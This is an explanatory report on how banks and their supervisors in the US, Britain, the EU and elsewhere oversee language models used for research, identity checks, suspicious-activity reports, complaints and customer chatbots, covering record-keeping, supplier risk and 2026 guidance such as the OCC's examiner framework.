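A model can summarize company filings, compare competitors and draft a research report, but it cannot certify one. Under the SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification, a research report that a brokerage gives to clients must include an analyst's certification that the views in it are the analyst's own. The analyst must also disclose whether any of their pay depended on those views. The regulation defines the analyst as the natural person "primarily responsible" for preparing the content.

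That definition is hard to apply if a model writes the whole report and a person spends ten minutes approving it. The firm could argue that the person is responsible because they chose the model's instructions and accepted its conclusions. It is safer for the analyst to decide on the recommendation first and then have the model help explain it.

The certification covers opinions, so it is a weak check on facts. An analyst may sincerely believe that a share is cheap and still sign a report with the wrong revenue figure. A supervisor must also approve research for retail investors, but a supervisor who reads only the report faces the same problem as the colleague who approved the furniture maker's loan.

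### Identity checks

When a US bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. The bank can use documents, databases or both, and the rule doesn't require an employee to look at each passport. A language model can extract the details from a scanned document and draft a note on a mismatch, such as a surname that changed after a marriage. The bank's written procedures must cover what happens when it cannot verify someone, including when to refuse the account, and in practice a person usually handles these cases.

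A human check is less useful against a good forgery. The law firm Covington, summarizing FINRA's 2026 oversight report, lists deepfakes and synthetic identities among the risks of generative AI. A synthetic identity combines real and invented details to create a person who does not exist. An employee watching a convincing fake video may do no better than software. But if an issuer has cryptographically signed a digital credential, a program can verify the signature without judging anyone's face. In September 2026 the OCC answered common questions about such credentials under the identification rule in a bulletin.

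### Alerts and suspicious-activity reports

Banks run software that flags unusual transactions, and analysts decide which alerts warrant a suspicious-activity report (SAR). A US bank files SARs with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting facts that may justify a report, or 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. A language model can summarize the account's history and draft the narrative that explains the suspicion.

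US rules put the duty to file suspicious activity reports on the bank, which must also appoint someone to manage its day-to-day compliance. British law puts duties on an individual, the bank's nominated officer, who must consider each internal report and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. An officer who has such grounds and fails to report them may be committing a crime. A model can prepare the papers for that officer but can't take over the decision.

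An invented detail in a suspicious activity report (SAR) could lead investigators to the wrong person, but a reviewer can compare the draft with the transactions. A summary that makes an alert look innocent is more dangerous, because an analyst who reads only the summary may close the alert. Suppose a restaurant makes 14 cash deposits of $9,500 in six weeks, and the model's summary is that the restaurant deposited $133,000 in cash, which is consistent with its business. That may be true, but it leaves out the size of each deposit. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting deposits to stay below that limit is a crime.

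The bank filed no report on the restaurant, so there is nothing for anyone outside the bank to read. In October 2025, US agencies also told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file. A bank that wants to know whether its model causes analysts to miss crimes therefore has to keep its own records of closed alerts and have someone re-examine a sample using the original transactions. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in this work increasingly depends more on recognizing when not to trust machine output than on getting information faster. Analysts would find that hard with the restaurant summary because nothing in it looks wrong.

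### Complaints and meeting notes

A model can sort incoming complaints, summarize the history and draft a reply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms to investigate each complaint competently, diligently and impartially, and normally to send a final response within eight weeks. Firms must also make a senior individual responsible for overseeing complaint handling. These rules do not require a person to decide every complaint, but a bank would find it hard to show that it had investigated diligently if the model had been given only the customer's email and nobody had looked at the account.

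Sorting errors can also cause errors in reports to regulators. US brokerages send FINRA quarterly statistics on written complaints. If a model labels 60 complaints about delayed transfers as general questions, the firm's report omits all 60, along with a pattern that might have revealed a fault in its transfer system. A person who reviews only the messages labeled as complaints will never see the missing ones, so the reviewer also has to sample those labeled as general questions.

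Summaries of client meetings are unusual because often only the people who attended can verify them. Suppose a client tells an adviser that she could accept losses on $50,000 of savings but not on the $200,000 she needs for a house. The model's summary describes her as "comfortable with investment losses". If another adviser uses that note three months later to recommend a stock fund for all $250,000, the recommendation will look well documented. The first adviser needs to correct the note on the day of the meeting, while they still remember the conversation. In the EU, firms must record certain client conversations about orders and may use written notes for in-person meetings, so the summary may be the official record.

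A recording would make the note easier to check, but some US states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. If an AI note-taker records a client there without consent, the recording is unlawful even if the adviser corrects every error in the summary.

### Customer data

Suppose a loan officer copies 300 customers' files into a personal account with a public chatbot and asks for a summary of each. Even if the summaries are perfect and the officer checks them all, the bank has a serious problem, because it has no suitable contract with the company that received the data.

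US privacy rules generally allow a bank to share customer data with a service provider without letting customers opt out, if the provider may use the data only for the bank's work. Security guidelines require the bank to choose its providers carefully and require them by contract to protect the data. The GDPR also requires a contract with anyone who processes personal data for the bank, and restricts transfers of that data outside the European Economic Area. A European bank may have to report a breach to its data-protection authority within 72 hours.

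A reviewer who corrects wrong figures in a chatbot's output cannot undo an improper transfer of data to the chatbot company. The bank can ask the company to delete the data, but may have no way to confirm that it did. If the company has already trained a model on the data, deleting it does not remove what the model learned.

People can still protect private data if they act before it is sent to a chatbot. A privacy officer can approve each use in advance, and the bank can remove names from files or block public chatbots on its computers. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests that banks may consider privacy separately for each use and reconsider it when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes. Under that approach, a bank that approved a tool for summarizing public filings would need to review privacy again before employees used it on loan files.

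Data can also reach the wrong people inside the bank. Investment banks separate staff who know about planned mergers from those who trade or write research. A search assistant with access to everyone's documents could reveal a merger to a trader. Correcting the answer afterward would not undo the disclosure, so the software has to apply each employee's access rights before it retrieves anything.

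### The secrecy of suspicious-activity reports

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) have stricter protection than ordinary customer data. A bank may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal its existence, because a suspect who learns of the report could destroy evidence or move the money. But the facts behind the report are not secret in the same way. Morrison Foerster's *Regulators Clarify* (2026) explains a joint statement of September 2, 2026, in which US agencies encouraged banks to give customers more of those facts.

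For instance, a bank may tell a customer that it restricted an account because of suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from. A well-informed customer might guess that the bank had filed a suspicious activity report (SAR), but that does not by itself make the message an unlawful disclosure. Telling the customer "we reported this payment on March 3" would be unlawful. The statement changed no legal requirements and gives banks no safe harbor, so they still have to judge each case.

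This distinction is easy to write into a template, but a model can easily miss it. If an employee asks an internal assistant why an account is frozen, the assistant may retrieve the SAR and mention it in a draft letter. Human review is valuable here because a trained reviewer can remove the sentence before the letter goes out. Preventing the assistant from searching SARs at all would be better still, since the employee may have had no reason to know about this one.

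Sending a draft SAR to an outside model may also disclose it improperly. The confidentiality rule binds a bank's agents as well as its employees, which gives some support for using a supplier under a strict contract but none for an analyst using a public chatbot. FinCEN guidance from September 2025 lets banks share transactions, account details and investigative materials with foreign institutions, but nothing that would reveal a SAR. An overseas team could therefore use a model to summarize the transactions behind an alert, but a prompt beginning "Improve this SAR" would reveal that a SAR exists.

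Even a careful bank cannot guarantee that its suspicious activity reports (SARs) stay secret. In November 2026, FinCEN took systems offline after a break-in, and *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency had not disclosed what the intruders obtained. Regulators then promised not to penalize certain banks for reports that the disruption delayed, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026). No AI system appears to have been involved, but a bank that drafts SARs with a model may create extra copies in its prompt logs without noticing, and each copy could be stolen.

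### Dependence on a supplier

Most banks rent their language models from outside companies. Suppose a financial-crime team writes 40 suspicious activity reports (SARs) a day with a model's help and could write 15 without it. If the supplier's service fails for ten working days, the team falls 250 reports behind, and some may miss the deadline. Reviewers can't help much, since there are no drafts to review. The bank needs a second supplier or enough people who can still write the reports.

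On September 11, 2026, four US agencies proposed new guidance on banks' relationships with third parties to replace their 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes a shift in focus from detailed procedures to material financial risks and violations of law. Banks would identify their risks, oversee them in proportion to their importance, decide which remaining risks to accept, and set up suitable governance. Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about its risks. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities.

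The proposal replaces the 2023 category of "critical activities" with a focus on "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or regulation, or if a disruption has a material likelihood of occurring and could materially harm the bank's finances. The supplier in the SAR example could well qualify, because an outage might cause the bank to miss legal deadlines. A supplier that only summarizes public company reports probably would not.

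This test works better for outages than for leaks. A note-taking service can run without interruption while its owner misuses recordings of customers, and it is unclear whether that counts as a "disruption". The agencies would also let banks leave some limited-risk suppliers, such as those that do clerical work, out of their inventories. Note-taking looks like clerical work, but a bank should judge the service by the data it receives, which includes details of clients' salaries, debts and divorces.

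In May, before the proposal, the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) presented trade groups' joint recommendations for changes, following a discussion that included suppliers of generative AI and cloud services. The proposal is not final, and Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment period to December 16. Like the guidance it would replace, the proposed guidance would not be binding. The agencies' separate guidance on model risk discusses suppliers' products, but the OCC confirms that it excludes generative AI.

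The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has bound financial firms since 17 January 2025. A bank must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services, which would normally include a rented language model, even if the bank uses it only for minor tasks. The contracts must state where the supplier will process and store data. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

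Leaving a model supplier is difficult, even with an exit plan. The bank can move its documents to another company, but the new model may answer the same instructions differently, so the bank has to repeat its tests and perhaps retrain its reviewers. DORA also requires banks to consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. Using two note-taking products does not remove that dependence if both run on the same model.

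A single bank has little influence over a huge supplier, and DORA partly addresses this by letting European supervisors oversee critical technology companies directly. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although banks can use some of their models through those clouds.

### Prompts, drafts and outputs

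As of August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had adopted record-keeping rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). The article draws on a panel organized by Red Oak, a technology firm. The ordinary rules therefore apply, and they set different periods for different records:

| Record | Minimum time a firm must keep it |
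|---|---|
| US brokerage's business communications, including internal memos | 3 years |
| Written complaints to a US brokerage | 4 years |
| SAR and its supporting documents at a US bank | 5 years after filing |
| Customer's identifying information at a US bank | 5 years after the account closes |
| Notes of client meetings about orders in the EU | 5 years, or up to 7 if the supervisor asks |

A research summary that an analyst emails to a colleague is a business communication, whether a person or a model wrote it. A prompt and an answer that the analyst never forwards are harder to classify, because only one person took part. A model's summary of transactions may count as a supporting document if the bank relies on it for a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN or law enforcement can then request it, so an investigator may read text that was meant for internal use.

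Firms can be penalized for missing records even when the work itself is accurate. By the end of 2024 the SEC had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms whose employees discussed business on WhatsApp and other personal channels that the firms did not archive. Most of those messages may have been harmless. An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot for work could leave the same gap in the firm's records, and a supervisor who reviews only the finished document would not find it.

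Human review can also erase evidence of a model's errors. If the loan officer corrects the furniture maker's cash flow and saves only the final memo, the bank will have no record that its model mixes up adjusted and audited figures. Keeping the source page, the prompt, the model version, the first draft and the officer's changes would let the bank find other memos with the same error.

But keeping everything increases the damage from a leak. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's data controls may have to cover the new data that a system creates, including logs and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning so that software can search it. Information from a customer's file may therefore remain in these other forms after the bank deletes the original. The GDPR forbids a firm to keep personal data for longer than it needs, so a European bank can't store every prompt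 forever. It has to decide which prompts are business records, restrict who can read them, and delete the rest on a schedule.

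## What oversight do bank supervisors expect?

US bank supervisors expect banks to control AI more tightly where a mistake would do more harm, and examiners ask banks how they do so. The supervisors do not specify which chatbot outputs a person must check. For 15 years the main federal guidance on models called for independent testing, but the version that replaced it in April 2026 does not cover generative AI. Britain and Canada define a model broadly enough to include a chatbot, and Britain also holds named executives responsible.

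### The 2011 guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk management, which bankers usually call SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted it in 2017. The guidance dealt with the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose. It defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or similar theories to turn data into quantitative estimates.

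The agencies expected banks to validate their models. Validators judged whether a model's design and data made sense, monitored it in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. Suppose a credit model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4 percent chance of defaulting within a year. About 40 should default. If 70 do, the model is probably wrong, because chance alone would seldom push the number above 52 if the borrowers' fortunes were independent. (In a recession they are not, so the validator also has to consider the economy.)

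The guidance also called for "effective challenge" by people who understood the model well enough to find its faults, had no stake in its success, and had enough influence to get it changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer would not meet all three conditions.

Humans oversaw the system rather than each output. Once independent staff had tested the model, the bank could rely on all 1,000 default estimates without anyone having to approve each one. The current argument for supervising a chatbot as a whole is based on the same idea, but a chatbot is much harder to test than a credit model.

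The 2011 definition is hard to apply to chatbots because it required a quantitative output, and chatbots write text. A language model that rates loan applicants from one to five fits the definition, but one that explains an overdraft charge arguably does not. Validating the explanations is also difficult because no later event, such as a default, shows whether they were right. A person has to check each answer against the actual charge, at least until the bank has a second system it trusts to do so.

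Judging the design is harder still. A validator can expect a reason why a scorecard gives points for time with an employer, but there is no comparable reason for any one of a language model's billions of numerical settings. The supplier may not disclose what text it used for training, and it may update the model after the bank has tested it.

Before launching an ordinary service chatbot, a bank can limit it to fees and account terms, test it on real customers' questions, and ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed. It can repeat the test before accepting a new version. The bank still cannot test every question a customer might ask, which is a good reason to keep monitoring the chatbot after launch. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion piece in American Banker, concludes that traditional validation before launch is "nearly impossible"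 for generative AI tools. That goes too far for a service chatbot, but the objection is stronger for a general assistant that employees can use for any task, because the bank does not know in advance what to test.

### What the April 2026 guidance left out

On April 17, 2026, the three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and governance, but the agencies now describe them as principles that each bank should fit to its own risks. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

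The agencies wrote that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". The new definition of a model also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind it, which is how most scripted chatbots work. The guidance does cover ordinary credit scorecards. If a lender's chatbot interviews applicants and passes the facts to a scorecard, the guidance therefore applies to the scoring but not the interview.

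The agencies also promised that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisory criticism is an examiner's formal finding that a bank needs to fix something, and ignoring it can lead to penalties or limits on the bank's growth. But the promise gives little protection to a bank with a chatbot, because the guidance does not apply to chatbots and an examiner could still criticize the bank for breaking consumer law or running its business unsafely.

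The agencies still expect banks to govern generative AI. American Banker's article on regulatory silence quotes a sentence from SR 26-2 under which a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. The bank therefore has to choose those controls with little help.

In the April bulletin, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request imposes no duties and gathers comments before the agencies decide whether to act. According to reports from June, the request was still planned, and it is unclear whether the agencies have published it since.

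### AI questions in routine examinations

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. In The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report from June, three unnamed sources all said that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners wanted banks, as part of routine examinations, to map their use of AI in higher-risk work, such as lending, identity checks and screening customers against sanctions lists. One of them said AI came up in every bank examination.

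Many of the examiners' questions were about people, including what human oversight a bank had, whether staff could shut a system down with a "kill switch", and who had the authority to do it. Examiners also asked whether a tool could reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits, how the bank supervised its suppliers and their subcontractors, and whether it could leave a supplier after a security failure.

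To use a kill switch effectively on a chatbot that answers overdraft questions at night, a bank needs someone on duty who would notice if the chatbot began quoting last year's fees, can switch it off without an executive's approval, and knows what customers will see instead. If nobody reads the transcripts until morning, the chatbot could quote the wrong fees for eight hours even if the switch works.

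The report is good evidence that examiners were asking banks about AI, but weaker on how consistently they asked, because it relies on a few people describing private conversations. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the OCC did not respond. The sources said examiners wanted to learn how banks use AI and were not yet telling banks what to do.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework for its examiners as Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already deals with other models. The framework therefore covers much of what the agencies left out in April, but it is addressed to examiners rather than banks.

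The term "super intelligence" comes from the Trump administration. The OCC cites Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on October 2, and uses the term for everything federal law previously called artificial intelligence, together with "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of those technologies". AI researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than any human, but the OCC's definition could also cover a program that sorts complaints into two folders.

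The person who approved the framework's AI-assisted text was a human in the loop as the framework defines the term, but the OCC does not record what that person checked.

The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars. The questions in the table's last column are examples for an overdraft chatbot and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Example |
|---|---|---|
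| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits the system to take | Can it only explain a charge, or refund one too? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | What does a customer lose if it misstates the fee? |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does a large refund wait for an employee? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | Who reads the transcripts, and which executive owns the chatbot? |
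| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Who answers customers if staff switch it off? |
| Assurance | The evidence that controls still work | Did anyone repeat the tests after the supplier's last update? |

Morrison Foerster notes that a bank's resilience plans may also address external AI agents that use its channels, such as a customer's own agent that logs in to pay bills. Banks have dealt with these agents mainly by changing their contracts, but a contract doesn't help detect an agent that has started sending payments to the wrong person.

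### More control where mistakes cost more

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls "could increase with the potential consequences" of an agent's failure or misuse, which matter more than how advanced the technology is. Greater potential harm may justify less autonomy, closer human oversight, more independent testing and better arrangements for recovery.

Suppose a bank uses the same language model in three ways. In the first, a chatbot explains overdraft charges. In the second, it also recommends refunds, and an employee approves each one. In the third, it pays refunds of up to $50 without an employee's approval. The third use puts the bank's money at risk directly, and a fault could repeat across thousands of accounts overnight. The first can also do harm, and its errors can be harder to detect. A wrong refund appears in the bank's accounts, where somebody may notice it, but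 a customer who believes a wrong explanation has no reason to report it.

According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may consider factors such as whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data are, how well the bank can explain the result, and what the system has permission to do. The framework gives an example method for sorting uses into risk tiers, but a bank doesn't have to adopt that method or set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept.

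The classification also depends on the degree of human oversight. If a bank adds an employee to approve refunds, the use may move to a lower tier with lighter controls. That is reasonable if the employee looks at the account before approving. But if the employee approves 400 refunds an hour, the controls are lighter even though the risk is the same. Officials have doubts about how much a human in the loop catches, so an examiner has good reason to ask for evidence about the review, such as how often employees reject a refund planted as a test.

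The framework lets banks choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume may all affect the choice. The effect of the first three is fairly clear, but high volume can favor either option. A chatbot with 10,000 conversations a day can harm more people than one with 50, which is a reason for closer oversight, but having a person approve every reply is also less practical. The OCC's principle would suggest limiting the busier chatbot to tasks for which monitoring is enough.

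Morrison Foerster also reports that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is useful advice for a chatbot because the same average can hide different failures. If a chatbot handles 99.5 percent of 10,000 conversations well, the other 50 might be harmless slips spread over many topics, or they might be all the conversations that day in which customers wrote that they had lost their job. Only the second pattern would show that the chatbot fails people who ask for hardship help.

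### Expectations that are not expectations

The OCC stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks. Banks are not supposed to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The text uses "may" and "could" throughout, so a bank that lacks one of the controls has not broken a rule.

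Many banks will probably treat the OCC's guidance for examiners as a checklist. Schroeder (2026) observes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such documents. As a result, small banks may do unnecessary paperwork in case an examiner asks for it, such as documenting a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours. The OCC tells examiners to adjust their work to a bank's size and to how much each use matters, but whether this prevents unnecessary paperwork will depend on individual examiners.

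### The states' examination playbook

State supervisors acted before the OCC. On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI Supervisory Framework to help state examiners assess AI, according to its announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, including many mortgage lenders and payment companies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

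State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, but most of the largest are national banks, which the OCC supervises. A state bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so both state and federal examiners could review the same chatbot. The playbook may matter more for nonbank lenders, because the state is often the only authority that examines them regularly. Without it, examiners might look less closely at a mortgage company's chatbot than at an identical one at a bank.

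State regulators' AI exam playbook covers generative AI, which the April guidance excluded, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, and PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) describes more concrete expectations about documenting its use, managing its risks and protecting consumers. Knowing which documents to have ready makes it easier for a firm to prepare for an examination, but having them does not show that anyone checked the chatbot's answers.

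### What other supervisors ask of people

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a bank must give named executives responsibility for particular parts of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can penalize the responsible executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. For example, if customers had complained about wrong fees for three months and the executive had never asked for the error figures, the executive would find it hard to argue that they had taken reasonable steps.

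The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, also expects an executive to take overall responsibility for model risk. This expectation is part of its model risk management principles, which have applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The principles cover models with qualitative output, which can include a chatbot's written answers. A chatbot can therefore be subject to independent validation, which US agencies no longer describe for generative AI. The principles don't apply to smaller banks without that permission, but executives at those banks are still accountable for the areas they run.

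Canada is taking a similar approach to testing. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions finished Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers models that use AI methods, including language models, at all federally regulated financial institutions. The amount of work depends on the model's risk, and reviewers must be independent of the model's developers. An independent reviewer is well placed to question whether a chatbot should answer hardship questions at all, which an employee checking individual replies might not think to do.

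In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) has guidelines on loan origination, in force since June 2021, that cover automated models used for credit decisions. They expect a bank to understand the models' limits, assess their output regularly, and have procedures for staff to override results and escalate cases. Because the guidelines are for lending, they would cover a chatbot that assesses an applicant but not one that explains a fee. In November 2025 the EBA compared the EU's AI Act with existing banking law and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The European Central Bank and national authorities, rather than the EBA, examine banks, and they must follow the EBA's guidelines or explain why they don't.

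Singapore's proposal is the closest to the OCC's principle. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including their use of generative AI and agents. A bank would list its AI uses and rate each by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. Human oversight and testing would depend on the rating. Comments closed on January 31, 2026, and MAS proposed to give firms twelve months after the final text to adjust, so the transition would end in February 2027 at the earliest. Unlike the OCC, MAS would tell banks directly what it expects.

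The Central Bank of the UAE's guidance on AI describes three models of oversight: a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and a human out of the loop, where the system acts without anyone approving or watching each result. Naming the third is useful because a bank must then admit that nobody is checking certain outputs and decide whether they are harmless enough to go unchecked. Many banks would describe a chatbot as having a human on the loop even when nobody is watching it late at night.

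| Supervisor | Main document | Status in December 2026 | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: OCC | Framework for examiners | In use since November 2026; sets no expectations for banks | Approve or monitor, depending on the consequences |
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority | Model risk principles | Applied since May 2024 | A named executive takes responsibility; independent staff validate |
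| EU: EBA | Loan origination guidelines | Applied since June 2021 | Understand credit models and be able to override them |
| Singapore: MAS | AI risk guidelines | Proposed November 2025; transition would run into 2027 | Oversee each use according to its risk rating |
| Canada: Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Guideline E-23 | Final; takes effect May 1, 2027 | Review models independently of their developers |
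| UAE: Central Bank | AI guidance | Guidance, not a binding rule | Choose between in, on and out of the loop |

None of these documents requires a person to approve every reply from an ordinary service chatbot. Hong Kong expects someone to check investment advice from a language model before a client sees it, which is more specific than anything in the table. Elsewhere, supervisors mostly ask who is responsible for the system, who tested it and who can stop it. A bank could therefore meet their expectations even if its chatbot sent a customer a wrong answer that no employee had read.

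### Room to innovate, or a gap?

Supporters of the US position think it gives banks room to use helpful tools. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favors lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she is also working with regulators abroad to emphasize innovation in banking. Lighter oversight makes sense for a tool that helps employees find the right form. If the bank had to validate it as thoroughly as a credit model, that could cost more than the tool saves, and customers would wait longer for their forms.

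Not using AI also carries a risk. American Banker's article on regulatory silence gives the example of cyberattacks. Criminals can use AI to search a bank's software for weaknesses without anyone's approval, so a bank that spends a year validating its own defensive tool may be less safe as a result. This argument is persuasive for security software but much weaker for a customer chatbot, because the bank usually has employees who can answer the same questions while it finishes testing.

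The other reading is that the agencies have left banks to guess what examiners expect. According to the opinion piece on model risk in American Banker, examiners will still ask a bank how it tests generative AI and who challenges it, and the bank needs an answer even if no guidance describes a good one. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that existing regulation was well suited to AI, but also that banks and examiners needed "a clear and consistent understanding" of what regulators expect. Six months later, the agencies removed generative AI from the document that came closest to providing that understanding.

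State attorneys general see the gap as a threat to the financial system. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, accepts that the guidance stopped short of rules but argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

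Since November, national banks have known that an examiner may ask about permissions, human oversight, testing and recovery. That weakens the complaint about a gap, but banks still do not know what counts as a good answer. For the chatbot that pays refunds of up to $50, no US supervisor has published an acceptable error rate, the number of transcripts staff should read, or the refund size above which an employee should give approval. One examiner might accept a weekly sample of 100 conversations and another might want 1,000. Examinations are confidential, so other banks cannot learn what either examiner accepted.

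Some of this vagueness is sensible, because a fixed number would be wrong for many banks and, given how fast the models change, out of date within a year. But large banks cope with it more easily than small ones, since they have validation teams and talk to examiners all the time. A community bank that rents its chatbot may copy a bigger bank's paperwork without understanding it, or decide not to offer the chatbot at all. The agencies could help such banks without writing a rule by publishing anonymous examples of oversight that examiners found adequate and inadequate. They could ask banks for examples in the promised request for information.

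## What do banks let chatbots do?

Large banks let language models write fairly freely for employees, who can correct the text, but restrict what the models write to customers. The two best-known customer chatbots in the US, Bank of America's Erica and Wells Fargo's Fargo, don't use a large language model to compose replies, according to the most detailed accounts of how they work. British banks are trying assistants that generate their own answers, and Lloyds has designed one that can make payments. Regulation only partly explains why banks are more cautious with customer chatbots.

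Most published results come from the banks themselves. PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) notes that banks have spent years giving investors usage counts and hours saved, while few have reported how much money AI makes. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of AI adoption because the term has no clear definition and there is no agreed way to measure the return.

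### Drafts and answers for employees

Morgan Stanley gives its financial advisers a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions from the bank's research and internal documents. The bank introduced it in 2023 and a year later added Debrief, which takes notes in client meetings if the client agrees, writes a summary and drafts a follow-up email. The adviser can edit the email and decides whether to send it. By the bank's own count, about 98 percent of adviser teams use the chatbot, but that figure doesn't measure how often it is wrong. In July, Wells Fargo (2026) launched AI Teammate, which finds information for its own advisers and helps with their everyday work.

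Employees at other banks use similar tools to answer clients' questions. Bank of America's *BofA’s New GenAI Assistant Transforms Global Payments Solutions* (2025) describes one for the team that serves its 40,000 business clients. The tool draws on more than 3,200 internal documents, such as product guides and term sheets, and answers within seconds. An employee passes the answer on to the client, but there is little human checking if the employee simply reads it out.

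Bank of America is more careful with Ask Merrill, which about 23,000 Merrill representatives use each month. Its library of about 10,000 answers comes from content writers and the bank's policies. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* reports that the bank is testing generative AI to write new answers. For example, the model condenses a six-page slide deck on handling a dead client's account into a short answer to the representative's question. A person reviews and approves the content.

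Wells Fargo has used AI agents to re-underwrite 15 years of archived loans, according to VentureBeat, which means assessing them again from the original documents. One agent fetched the files, another extracted the contents, and others matched the data to the bank's records and did the calculations. A person reviewed the final output. The work is internal and nobody is waiting for an answer, so the bank has time to check the result against the original documents.

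The main gain NatWest reports from such tools is saved staff time. According to Computer Weekly, the bank says automatic summaries of customer calls have saved more than 70,000 staff hours in its retail business. It is unclear whether NatWest subtracted the time employees spent correcting them.

### Suggestions during a call

Bank of America's call-center staff use EricaAssist while they talk to customers. Bank of America (2026) announced in July that it had added generative AI to the tool, which more than 18,000 employees use. It summarizes why the customer is calling, gathers the relevant information and recommends next steps in under three seconds. The employee decides what to tell the customer.

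The bank reports that EricaAssist shortens the average call by nearly a minute. If each of the 18,000 employees took 40 calls a day, that would save about 12,000 hours daily. But the bank did not publish a comparison group, and its figure doesn't separate the effect of the new features from that of the older parts of the tool. A shorter call may also mean that the employee accepted the first suggestion.

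Much better evidence comes from outside banking. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that sells business software. In 2020 and 2021 the company introduced an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies during text chats. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. They received the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their work with changes in the work of colleagues who did not have it yet.

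Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30 percent. Agents who had the assistant and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often.

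The tool was trained on the company's chats, with an emphasis on those of its best agents, which probably explains why beginners gained most and experts had little to learn from it. The rollout was mostly not random, but the researchers tracked the same agents before and after they got the tool, so the result does not depend on early users having already been better.

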